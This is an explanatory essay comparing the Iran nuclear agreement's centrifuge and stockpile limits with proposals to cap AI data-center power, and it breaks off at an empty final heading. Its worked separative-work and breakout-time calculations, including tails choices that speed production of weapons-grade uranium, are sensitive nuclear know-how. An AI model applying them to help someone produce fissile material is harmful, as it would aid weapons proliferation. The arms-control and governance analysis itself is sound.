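# Uranium enrichment limits as a precedent for capping AI data-center power

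## Uranium enrichment, separative work and data-center power

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium. The same machines can make the lightly enriched uranium that nuclear power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, so governments have tried to limit how much enrichment a country can do. In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran agreement), Iran agreed with six powers to limit the number and type of its enrichment machines.

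Some people now propose to limit artificial intelligence in a similar way, by capping the megawatts or gigawatts of electric power available to data centers. These buildings hold thousands of specialised processors, which developers use to train and run large AI models. Whether uranium enrichment limits are a good model for power caps depends a good deal on what each kind of limit measures.

### Isotopes, centrifuges and cascades

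Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, whose nucleus has three fewer neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus struck by a neutron splits readily and releases two or three more neutrons, so enough uranium-235 in one place can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain one on its own, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026).

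Most power reactors run on uranium with about 3–5% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and material, classes uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched. A bomb is possible in theory at around 20%, but it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a vacuum tube where a rotor spins at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A temperature difference along the tube makes the gas circulate, carrying richer gas to one end and poorer gas to the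 other, where pipes remove them, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

A single gas centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Engineers therefore pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas forward to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), a survey of the machines at the country's three declared enrichment sites, puts the newer Iranian cascades at roughly 170 centrifuges each.

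Seen from outside, a plant has one stream going in and two coming out. The feed is usually natural uranium. The product is the enriched uranium the operator wants. The tails are the depleted remainder, usually with 0.2–0.4% uranium-235 still in them. Apart from small losses no uranium disappears on the way, so both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must balance. Write F, P and T for the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xt for the fraction of uranium-235 in each:

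F = P + T

F·xf = P·xp + T·xt

These two equations give F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt). Holdren calculates that, with 0.3% tails and natural uranium rounded to 0.7%, each kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5% takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium. At 93%, a level used in weapons, each kilogram takes 232 kg.

### Separative work

The mass balance gives amounts of uranium but no measure of the effort of sorting it. For that the industry uses the separative work unit, or SWU. The separative work S in a job is

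S = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

Holdren refers readers to an online calculator instead of giving this formula, but a pocket calculator with a logarithm key is enough to use it. V, the value function, measures how far a mixture is from an even blend of the two isotopes. It is zero at 50% and rises toward both ends of the scale, because nearly pure uranium-238 is as well sorted as nearly pure uranium-235. S is the amount of sorting in the two streams leaving the plant minus the amount in the feed.

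The formula uses only masses and concentrations, so a SWU is the same amount of separation whatever equipment does it. The number of SWU needed also depends on the tails level the operator chooses. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a kilogram of 5% uranium takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium with tails at 0.25%, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg with tails at 0.20%. Lower tails save uranium but require more separative work, so a SWU total means little without the tails level.

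The worked example here is the uranium needed for one bomb. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could build a nuclear explosive. For high enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* notes that the figure allows for losses in manufacture and differs from a critical mass, the least that will sustain a chain reaction. Holdren's round numbers are 50 kg of uranium enriched to 93% for a crude gun-type bomb and about half that for an implosion design.

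At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 sits in 25 ÷ 0.90 = 27.78 kg of uranium. Take natural uranium at 0.71% and tails at 0.3%. The mass balance gives 6,077.2 kg of feed and 6,049.5 kg of tails. The value function comes to 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8704 for the feed. So

S = 27.78 × 1.7578 + 6,049.5 × 5.7713 − 6,077.2 × 4.8704

S = 49 + 34,913 − 29,598 ≈ 5,360 SWU

That is about 193 SWU per kilogram of product (Holdren gets 202 for 93% uranium). The product's own term is tiny, and nearly all of the total comes from depleting six tonnes of natural uranium from 0.71% to 0.3% uranium-235.

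A centrifuge's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. Iran Watch rates Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, at about 0.8 SWU per year and the later IR-6 at 6–10. Holdren takes 50 as typical of modern commercial machines in Europe and the United States. At these rates, producing one significant quantity in a year would take about 6,700 IR-1s or 107 of the commercial machines. Fueling a large reactor for a year takes far more separative work than making a bomb, at 140,000 to 146,000 SWU. A plant just big enough to supply one such reactor could therefore, in principle, enrich about 26 or 27 significant quantities a year.

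The effort is also very unevenly spread over the climb from 0.71% to 90%. If the tails stay at 0.3% throughout, the work of the separate steps adds up exactly to the work of doing it all in one run, and one can see how the 5,360 SWU divide:

| Uranium-235 share reached | Uranium still in process (kg) | SWU spent so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% (natural) | 6,077 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 739 | 3,450 | 64% |
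| 5% | 530 | 3,820 | 71% |
| 20% | 126 | 4,850 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 5,240 | 98% |
| 90% | 28 | 5,360 | 100% |

The row for 3.67% matters most here, since that was the highest level the Iran agreement allowed. Nearly two thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by that point, even though 3.67% looks close to natural uranium and far from weapons grade. This is because the plant has already discarded seven eighths of the material, leaving the machines only 739 kg to sort, as the second column shows. Holdren also gets 71% for reactor fuel at 5%, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also gets 90% for uranium at 20%.

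These shares change if the operator changes the tails partway through. *Coming Up Short*, a post with rough calculations of how fast Iran could produce a bomb's worth of uranium, assumes wasteful tails of 1.5% for the step from 3.67% to 90%. Each kilogram of 90% uranium then uses about 40 kg of 3.67% material, compared with 27 kg in the table, but this step takes only about 40 SWU. More than 80% of the total work is therefore complete at 3.67%. A state with plenty of low-enriched uranium and little time would have good reason to use this method.

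### From electric power to computation

An AI chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), does arithmetic. Its work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Developers use AI chips for training, the long computation that produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users.

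Much of a data center's electricity does not reach the GPUs. The research organisation Epoch AI breaks down the peak draw of a large AI data center, mostly from the design figures of one NVIDIA system. For every watt that goes to the GPUs, another 0.53 goes to the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory and links between chips). Equipment outside the servers, chiefly network switches, adds 14% to that sum. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion add 40% to the new total. The site therefore draws 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches the GPUs. Of each megawatt at the site, about 410 kW goes to the GPUs and about 290 kW to cooling, lighting and conversion losses.

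The last of those factors is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment draws. It varies a lot from site to site. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling alone at about 7% of consumption in efficient large data centers and over 30% in inefficient ones.

To get from power to computation, one divides the site's power by what each chip takes, with its share of all this overhead included, and multiplies by what each chip does:

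computation = (power ÷ power per chip, including cooling and overhead) × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' top speed that they reach on average.

One megawatt can run about 250 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which are now in full production, for a year. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 227 kW on its highest power setting, or 3.15 kW per chip including the rest of the rack's equipment. (Tom's Hardware reported that the chip alone takes about 2.3 kW.) Equipment outside the racks adds 14%, based on Epoch AI's figure for the previous generation. A PUE of 1.1, the value NVIDIA gives for its liquid-cooled Rubin systems, brings the total to 3.95 kW per chip, or about 4 kW.

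Each chip has a top speed of 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, on the specifications that NVIDIA publishes, so the 250 together could reach about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Assume a utilization of 40%. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, and

250 × (17.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Every number on that line except the seconds is debatable. The 40% is only a plausible assumption. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers work at 80% of their maximum in training and 20% in inference. It uses these figures to estimate electricity use, though, and a server can be busy while its chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. The year's total would double at 80% and halve at 20%.

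The number of chips a megawatt can support is also uncertain. At Epoch AI's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4, it supports only about 200. NVIDIA advertises 400 at a site built for its power-management software, which holds the chips below full power and moves unused power allowance between racks. NVIDIA's figure is an illustrative case for inference, and the company acknowledges that training leaves less power to spare.

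Number format also matters, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. The same Rubin chip does 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 35 × 10^15 in the 4-bit format that NVIDIA offers for training, which would put the year's total at 1.3 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, respectively. A count of FLOP should therefore be reported with the number format, much as a count of SWU should be reported with the tails. All of this variation occurs within a single model of chip, before any comparison between generations.

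### Capacity and output

Both fields measure capacity and output in different units, but people often confuse the two. Capacity is the rate at which the installed machines can work, whether or not they are running, and is measured in SWU per year for a centrifuge plant and FLOP/s for a data center. Output is the amount they have already produced or performed, such as a stockpile of enriched uranium or the FLOP that went into a training run. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU per year that stands idle for six months and then runs for six has an output of 2,500 SWU.

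The Iran agreement limited both enrichment capacity, by allowing only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium, and output, by capping the stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg (Arms Control Association, *Understanding Breakout Calculations*). A cap on the megawatts available to data centers would be a capacity limit, using power as a proxy for FLOP/s. An output limit on AI would have to count something else, such as the total FLOP of a training run.

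Smith and colleagues note that a data center's "capacity" in megawatts can mean either the computing load the building can serve or the grid connection its owner has requested, which also covers cooling and a safety margin. They put average use of grid connections at around 50%, but warn that the documentation is limited. The worked example above uses a third measure, the power a site actually draws when its chips run at their full rating.

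### Centrifuge and chip side by side

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lay the two technologies next to each other in an appendix. They match the single AI chip with the single centrifuge and the data center with the enrichment plant. What passes through the chips is data, so data takes the place of uranium, and a trained model takes the place of the enriched product. A model above some level of capability would correspond to high enriched uranium and one below it to low enriched uranium. With the units added, the pairing looks like this:

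| | Enrichment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Site | Enrichment plant | Data center |
| What goes through it | Uranium hexafluoride gas | Data |
| What comes out | Enriched uranium | A trained model, or a model's answers |
| Capacity | SWU per year | FLOP/s |
| Work done | SWU | FLOP |
| Electric power going in | Megawatts | Megawatts |

The last row is the same on both sides because an enrichment plant also has a megawatt rating. Holdren calculates that the centrifuges serving a large reactor draw only about 2 MW. Megawatts measure the power the machines draw, while SWU measure the useful work they do, and the ratio between the two depends on the machine.

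The amount of enrichment a megawatt can support depends heavily on the process. One megawatt for a year is 8.76 million kilowatt-hours. Gaseous diffusion, the older process, pushed uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers and used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a megawatt yielded about 3,500 SWU in a year, well short of what a significant quantity requires. For modern centrifuges, the World Nuclear Association gives about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU and Holdren gives 100 to 150. At 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the same megawatt delivers 58,000 SWU in a year, enough for nearly 11 significant quantities, and at 50 it delivers 175,000, enough for 33.

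The corresponding ratio for a data center is its performance per watt, the FLOP/s it can deliver for each watt it draws. In the Rubin example, this is about 4.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Anyone who knows only a site's power draw needs to get this ratio from another source to estimate how much the site can compute.

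## What the Iran nuclear agreement limited and how breakout time was calculated

Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) concluded their agreement in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Six days later, the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution reproduces the agreement's text, including Annex I, which lists what Iran could build, run and keep. The Council also decided that the agreement set no precedent for any other state. That clause concerns states' rights under nuclear law and doesn't prevent people from using the method in other fields.

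### The limits in Annex I

Paragraph 27 of the annex holds the central limit. For 10 years Iran would keep its enrichment capacity to no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades, "in their current configurations in currently operating units" at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Several other limits also affected how fast Iran could make weapons-grade uranium:

| What the annex limited | Limit | Years | Paragraph |
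|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades | 10 | 27 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 | 28 |
| Enrichment at Fordow, the second plant | None | 15 | 45 |
| Centrifuges kept at Fordow | 1,044 IR-1s | 15 | 46 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | 15 | 56 |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | 15 | 72 |

Iran could keep its surplus centrifuges in storage instead of destroying them. Paragraph 29 required it to move them, with their pipework, valves and power equipment, from the Natanz enrichment halls to another hall at the site, under continuous IAEA monitoring. The surplus included about 1,000 IR-2m machines, a newer and more powerful model. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace one that the IAEA had confirmed was broken.

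Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, could hold no nuclear material for 15 years. Iran could use 348 of the centrifuges there to separate stable isotopes of other elements, and most of the rest would stand idle.

The 300 kg cap in paragraph 56 refers to the weight of the gas, uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran had to dilute anything above the cap to the natural enrichment level or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Finished reactor fuel from abroad did not count toward the cap, and neither did fuel made in Iran if a joint working group agreed that it would be hard to turn back into gas. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges to produce 100 kg of low-enriched gas every month. At that rate, Iran would reach the cap often.

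Under paragraphs 61 to 63, Iran could manufacture only the centrifuges it needed for the program set out in the annex. It had to replace broken IR-1s from storage and could make new ones only if the stock fell to 500, no faster than its machines were breaking down. From the end of year 8 it could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but until the end of year 10 it had to leave out the rotors, the spinning parts without which a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium.

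Iran could continue research on small numbers of newer centrifuges, provided that it mixed the enriched and depleted streams back together so that no enriched uranium accumulated. IAEA inspectors could visit Natanz daily for 15 years, and could count and number every rotor tube in the country for 20 years.

### A count of machines

Although paragraph 27 uses the words "enrichment capacity", it gives no figure in SWU. It counts machines of one named type, piped together as they already were. The number itself comes from the plumbing: 16 cascades of 164 machines and 14 cascades of 174 make exactly 5,060. (Lewis, in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*, prints the two cascade counts the other way round, which would make 5,080.)

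The enrichment capacity of those 5,060 machines depended on each one's output. At 0.66 separative work units (SWU) a year per machine, they could produce about 3,300 SWU a year, and at 1.0 they could produce 5,060. Both figures came up in the talks. If Iran had increased the output of its IR-1s, paragraph 27 would not have required it to remove any machines. A rule tying the number of machines to their measured SWU was to apply only from year 11.

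The negotiators discussed capping SWU directly. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a hostile essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) written during the talks, traces the idea to Iran. Iran proposed to keep a large number of centrifuges and spin them more slowly, but an operator can speed them up again. US officials proposed instead to limit the gas going into the machines, and FPRI objected that nobody knew how quickly Iran could make more gas. The essay relies on press reports for much of this, so the details of the offers are second-hand. The objection to slowing the centrifuges seems sound in any case, because the unused capacity would have remained installed.

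The final agreement fixed the type of centrifuge Iran could use to enrich uranium, cut the number and required the surplus to be stored. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on how many chips of a specified model a developer could run in a particular building, whereas a megawatt limit would let the developer choose the chip.

### How the negotiators arrived at 5,060

The negotiations started from a freeze that Iran accepted in an interim agreement of November 2013. The agreement took effect in January 2014, and the parties extended it twice. Under it, Iran stopped installing centrifuges, put no uranium in its new IR-2m centrifuges, and stopped enriching uranium to nearly 20%. Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and colleagues (2015) counted the centrifuges in May 2015 from the IAEA's inspection reports, in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*. They work at the Institute for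 Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington. The table leaves out a small pilot plant at Natanz.

| | Installed, May 2015 | Enriching, May 2015 | Allowed to enrich under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 | 15,420 | 9,156 | 5,060 |
| Natanz, IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 | 0 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 696 | 0 |
| Total | 19,138 | 9,852 | 5,060 |

The freeze stopped Iran from adding enrichment capacity, but Iran kept enriching uranium to below 5% on the centrifuges already running. It promised to convert the new product into an oxide, which could not be fed straight back into centrifuges. By May 2015 it was 1,106 kg behind on that promise and held 8,714 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that the stock in October 2015 would have been enough for about seven warheads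 if enriched further. Without any agreement, Iran could also have had many more centrifuges. Lewis notes that it planned to install about 50,000 at Natanz alone.

According to FPRI, the United States first proposed limiting Iran to 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran wanted to keep far more and had long insisted it would never destroy a centrifuge. By early 2015, the press was reporting compromises ranging from 4,000 to 6,500 centrifuges. On 2 April, in Lausanne, the two sides announced a framework that allowed Iran 6,104 installed centrifuges, with 5,060 of them enriching uranium.

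*Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, 2015), a Harvard briefing for members of Congress, prints the American and Iranian summaries of that framework one after the other. According to the American summary, Iran will cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds. According to the Iranian one, "more than 5,000" machines will go on enriching and no facility will close. Both governments were describing the same number, and the cut in machines actually enriching was about half.

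The American side derived the number from a target for breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the US summary, breakout time was two to three months in April 2015 and would be at least a year under the agreement, for at least ten years.

One reason for requiring a one-year breakout time is that other countries need time to respond. Albright and Stricker argue in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* that few international responses, even military ones, take less than 6 to 12 months to organize, and that this period implies a limit on the number of centrifuges. Detection also takes time. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, thought that inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran hid the violation, they would have to rely on samples of dust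 and residue from the plant. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen (2015) allows at least two months for the first results and another month for a second set to confirm them.

An FPRI essay doubts that a one-year breakout time is useful. It argues that bombing the plants would take a few weeks at most, and that a government already racing for a bomb is unlikely to be talked out of it in the remaining months. It also cites Gary Samore, President Obama's former coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who explained that the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and to allies. That may well be true, but it does not show that a year was useless. Heinonen allows three months for detecting a concealed violation, which would have used up all the breakout time Iran had in early 2015.

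### Working out the breakout time

Breakout time covers only the production of the uranium. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, build the rest of the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. US intelligence also thought that Iran, if it decided to build a bomb, would be more likely to use a secret plant than a declared one. Analysts can still use breakout time to compare one set of limits with another from a few published numbers.

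*Coming Up Short*, the post with rough breakout calculations, splits the job into two stages. Iran first enriches natural uranium to 3.67% until it has enough feed, and then takes that feed to 90%. With the agreement's limits, and with each IR-1 doing 1 SWU a year, the sum goes like this:

1. A bomb's worth is 25 kg of 90% uranium. At 40 kg of feed per kilogram of product, that takes 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium.
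2. The permitted stock supplies 203 kg of it, so Iran has to make another 797 kg.
3. Each kilogram of 3.67% uranium takes 4.7 SWU to make from natural uranium, so the missing feed takes about 3,750 SWU.
4. At 5,060 SWU a year, building up the feed takes 3,750 ÷ 5,060 = 0.74 years, or 8.9 months.
5. Taking the feed to 90% costs 40 SWU per kilogram of product. That is another 1,000 SWU, or 2.4 months.

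Enrichment would take 11.3 months in total. Operators would also need a few weeks to reconfigure the plant, because a cascade arranged to make 3.67% uranium has too few stages to reach 90% in one pass. That brings the breakout time to about a year.

The post *Coming Up Short* prints a tails level of 0.003% for the first stage, but its figures of 8.5 kg of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU fit tails of 0.3%. At 0.003%, the work would be about 21 SWU per kilogram. The post also gets nine months of enrichment, rather than the 11.3 calculated above, because it treats the 300 kg of gas as if it were all uranium and assumes that Iran adds two cascades of about 170 machines every month from the start. On those assumptions, the feed takes seven months and the second stage a little under two. The author reaches "closer to a year" by adding time for reconfiguration, and admits to some hand-waving there.

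The result also depends on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need. Samore defines breakout as producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 27.8 kg at that enrichment, which takes 12.8 months to produce by the same two stages.

Lower tails, on the other hand, could shorten the breakout time. The second stage is wasteful, with tails of 1.5%. If Iran kept the tails at 0.3% throughout, producing a significant quantity would take 5,360 SWU, as in the earlier worked example. The permitted stock already contains about 950 of those, so the rest would take 10.5 months. But Iran would need a more elaborate arrangement of cascades, and setting it up might take as long as it saved.

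All of these results depend heavily on the small stock. If Iran had kept its 8.7 tonnes of low-enriched gas, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have skipped the first stage and finished in 2.4 months.

With the stock fixed at 300 kg, breakout time is roughly inversely proportional to enrichment capacity. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* uses this to estimate how many centrifuges Iran would need for a four-week breakout. Four weeks is a thirteenth of a year, so Iran would need 13 times as many machines, or about 65,000 IR-1s. The estimate omits the time needed to re-pipe the machines, and having more of them does not shorten that time.

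### The disputed inputs

The agreement limited the number of centrifuges to achieve a target breakout time, so negotiators needed an estimate of how much enrichment work each centrifuge could do. Albright and colleagues report that early in 2015 Iranian negotiators argued for 0.6 SWU per IR-1 per year, while the United States and its partners held out for 0.9 to 1.0. A lower figure allows more centrifuges for the same breakout time.

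Iran's position often appears as 0.66, for example in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Heinonen and Simon Henderson. But in the report by Albright and colleagues, 0.66 is their calculated average for Natanz between November 2014 and February 2015. The difference between 0.6 and 0.66 hardly matters. Iran's 0.6 was apparently a round 1.0 in a unit based on kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which converts exactly to 0.68.

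Putting each figure through the five steps above shows what was at stake:

| SWU per IR-1 per year | Whose figure | Months of enrichment with 5,060 machines | Machines that would take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Iran's proposal | 18.8 | 7,900 |
| 0.66 | Average for winter 2014–15 | 17.1 | 7,200 |
| 0.9 | Washington, low end | 12.5 | 5,300 |
| 1.0 | Washington, high end | 11.3 | 4,750 |
| 1.3 | Heinonen and Henderson's worst case | 8.7 | 3,650 |

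The agreed 5,060 centrifuges fall within Washington's range and far below the number Iran's figure would have justified. The model is too crude to prove that the negotiators used the same calculation, but the result suggests that Washington's figure prevailed. Iran's own long-term enrichment plan, submitted to the IAEA under the agreement, later put an IR-1's output at roughly 1 SWU a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

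Iran's low figure had a basis in measurement. To get their averages, Albright and colleagues take the low-enriched uranium that Natanz produced, calculate the SWU needed to make it, and divide by the number of machines in the cascades receiving gas, including broken ones. During the winter of 2014–15 Iran replaced fewer of its broken IR-1s, so the average fell. The institute had suspected a bargaining tactic and thought it was at least partly right, but it left the motive open because Iran may simply have decided to stop building IR-1s.

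Washington had the better argument, because a breakout estimate is supposed to show what the machines could do if Iran were in a hurry, and Iran would then fix its broken centrifuges. For most of 2010, the average at Natanz had been about 0.9.

The 1.3 in the last row of the table is less well supported. It comes from an August 2014 remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. In their Washington Institute paper, Heinonen and Henderson assume that he meant the hexafluoride unit, convert the figure to 1.3 and conclude that the real breakout time might be seven or eight months. But "less than 2" is an upper limit, and the inspection data show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. Their proposed remedy, which does not depend on the remark, was for the final deal to limit installed capacity to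 5,000 SWU a year, whatever the number of machines.

Analysts also disagreed about how long reconfiguration would take. An apparently semi-official Iranian study, posted online during the talks, estimated at least six months for reconfiguration and at least 18 months for the whole breakout with the centrifuges Iran then had. Albright and Stricker reply that reconfiguration would take weeks, and that Iranian officials had talked of reconnecting cascades in about a day. They also object that the study started from natural uranium when Iran had tonnes of enriched feed, left out half the installed centrifuges and counted the same inefficiencies twice. With those choices corrected, the study's own data give a breakout time of two to three months.

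Experts who all wanted tight limits could disagree almost as widely. Heinonen calculated a breakout time of seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas. The Institute for Science and International Security, as quoted by FPRI, calculated a year for 6,000 machines and the same stock. At 1 SWU per machine, the five steps above give 7.6 months for Heinonen's case and 8.2 months for the institute's, so the institute must have assumed weaker machines, larger losses or a longer set-up. Heinonen said at the time that it was important to know what parameters Washington had used.

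The last dispute was about the IR-2m centrifuges in storage. The official estimate of 12 months assumed that Iran would leave them there. The Institute for Science and International Security thought a government breaking out would probably reinstall them, and estimated seven months if it did. That figure is plausible. Estimates of the IR-2m's output ranged from 3 to 5 SWU a year, so 1,008 of them would add 3,000 to 5,000 SWU a year to the 5,060 from the centrifuges already running. If they ran from the first day, the enrichment would take 5.6 to 7.0 months.

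Reinstalling the stored centrifuges would take time, but how much was uncertain. FPRI reports that the institute's analysts could not think of a way to disable a centrifuge plant that would take more than six months to undo, and that North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected. IAEA monitoring of the storage hall would probably reveal the move early, but it would not slow the centrifuges once they were running.

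## Three views on whether enrichment limits are a model for AI

To address fears that Iran would build a bomb, negotiators limited its centrifuges, which inspectors could count. People disagree about whether a similar approach could work for AI. Some would cap data centers' electric power. Others would limit the computation used to train a model, or what developers may do with their chips, and would use power consumption only to help locate the chips. A third group accepts countable limits for weapons but thinks they don't suit AI at all.

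### Capping the power

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China negotiate limits on how many gigawatts of additional data centers they can build. He calls such an agreement coarse but thinks it would work. He thinks the next step in the race is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He expects this to depend heavily on "massive capacity additions", so limiting them would significantly delay it.

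One gigawatt can power about 250,000 Rubin chips, assuming 250 per megawatt as in the earlier worked example. Together they could perform roughly 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A limit that stopped ten planned gigawatts would keep 2.5 million of these chips out of AI development. Even if the sites held only half as many, the limit would still keep out more than a million.

One objection is that Washington and Beijing do not trust each other. Wenger replies that Washington and Moscow didn't either, and he models his checks on those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states declare their nuclear sites. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, backed by seals and cameras, and its inspectors visit the sites, sometimes at short notice. Wenger proposes that states declare every data center of a gigawatt or more, keep accounts of processors and memory chips, and admit inspectors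 from a similar organization. He states the limit in gigawatts but would not rely on electricity readings alone to enforce it.

He considers large data centers easier to find than enrichment plants because satellites can see them and they draw so much power and give off so much heat. Holdren's figures support this view, since they imply that a gigawatt data center draws about 500 times as much power as the centrifuges that serve a large reactor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them.

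Wenger would limit only additions, so existing data centers could keep running. The closest counterpart in the Iranian case is therefore the interim freeze, not the 2015 cuts. A freeze is easier to accept because nobody has to switch anything off. Iran's freeze lasted the 18 months that negotiators needed to settle the final terms, and Wenger mainly wants a power cap in order to gain time.

He also thinks the AI companies would gain. Their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so each further round of building brings in less while costing more. No developer can slow down alone without falling behind, but all of them would benefit if they slowed down together. China would get time to build up demand at home, and the United States would get time to fix its energy policy. Other countries, which are far behind, could join the treaty and build more gigawatt data centers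 to serve their own populations. Wenger accepts that a slowdown would probably cause the stock market to fall, but he prefers a managed fall now to a worse one later.

He writes that opposition to new data centers is one of the few things on which the American left and right agree. An AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, with majorities in every political party. This is some evidence of public support for a slowdown, but the question was about the speed of AI, not data centers, so it is weak evidence of support for slowing AI by limiting them.

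Sastry and colleagues had worked out the comparison with enrichment in more detail two years earlier. They pair chips with centrifuges and point out that enrichment capacity became a focus of nonproliferation because it mostly determines breakout time. They find the nuclear record encouraging. Governments and inspectors track uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant and beyond. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons and there has never been an act of nuclear terrorism, which they credit partly to the control regime.

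AI may be easier to control than uranium enrichment in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricts trade in equipment that has both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails in some respects. Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, unlike a capable model. Chips are also not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the instruments that detect smuggled uranium, and inspectors cannot check declarations by measuring radiation.

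The most serious flaw in the analogy is that a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a person with moderate skill can run the model on far less computing power than it took to train. A state that obtains a bomb design still has to make the nuclear material. A power cap could delay the training of a dangerous model but do little about one that was already public.

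*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also makes the comparison, and proposes an international AI agency and a treaty on secure chips. It includes a photograph of a 960 MW Amazon data center campus with its nuclear power station to argue that outsiders can detect and monitor both. But the proposal's leverage comes from controlling the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data center. The comparison with enrichment therefore supports counting chips at least as well as counting megawatts.

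Wenger's use of megawatts as the unit is unusual among proposals for AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals from 2024 and 2025. Four of them set thresholds, all in FLOP, and three of those add a second threshold in FLOP/s or number of chips. Five of the eight include power monitoring, but only to find hidden data centers. A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends both preparing verification measures with China and having Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America, two positions that conflict under Wenger's plan.

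### Limiting computation or its use

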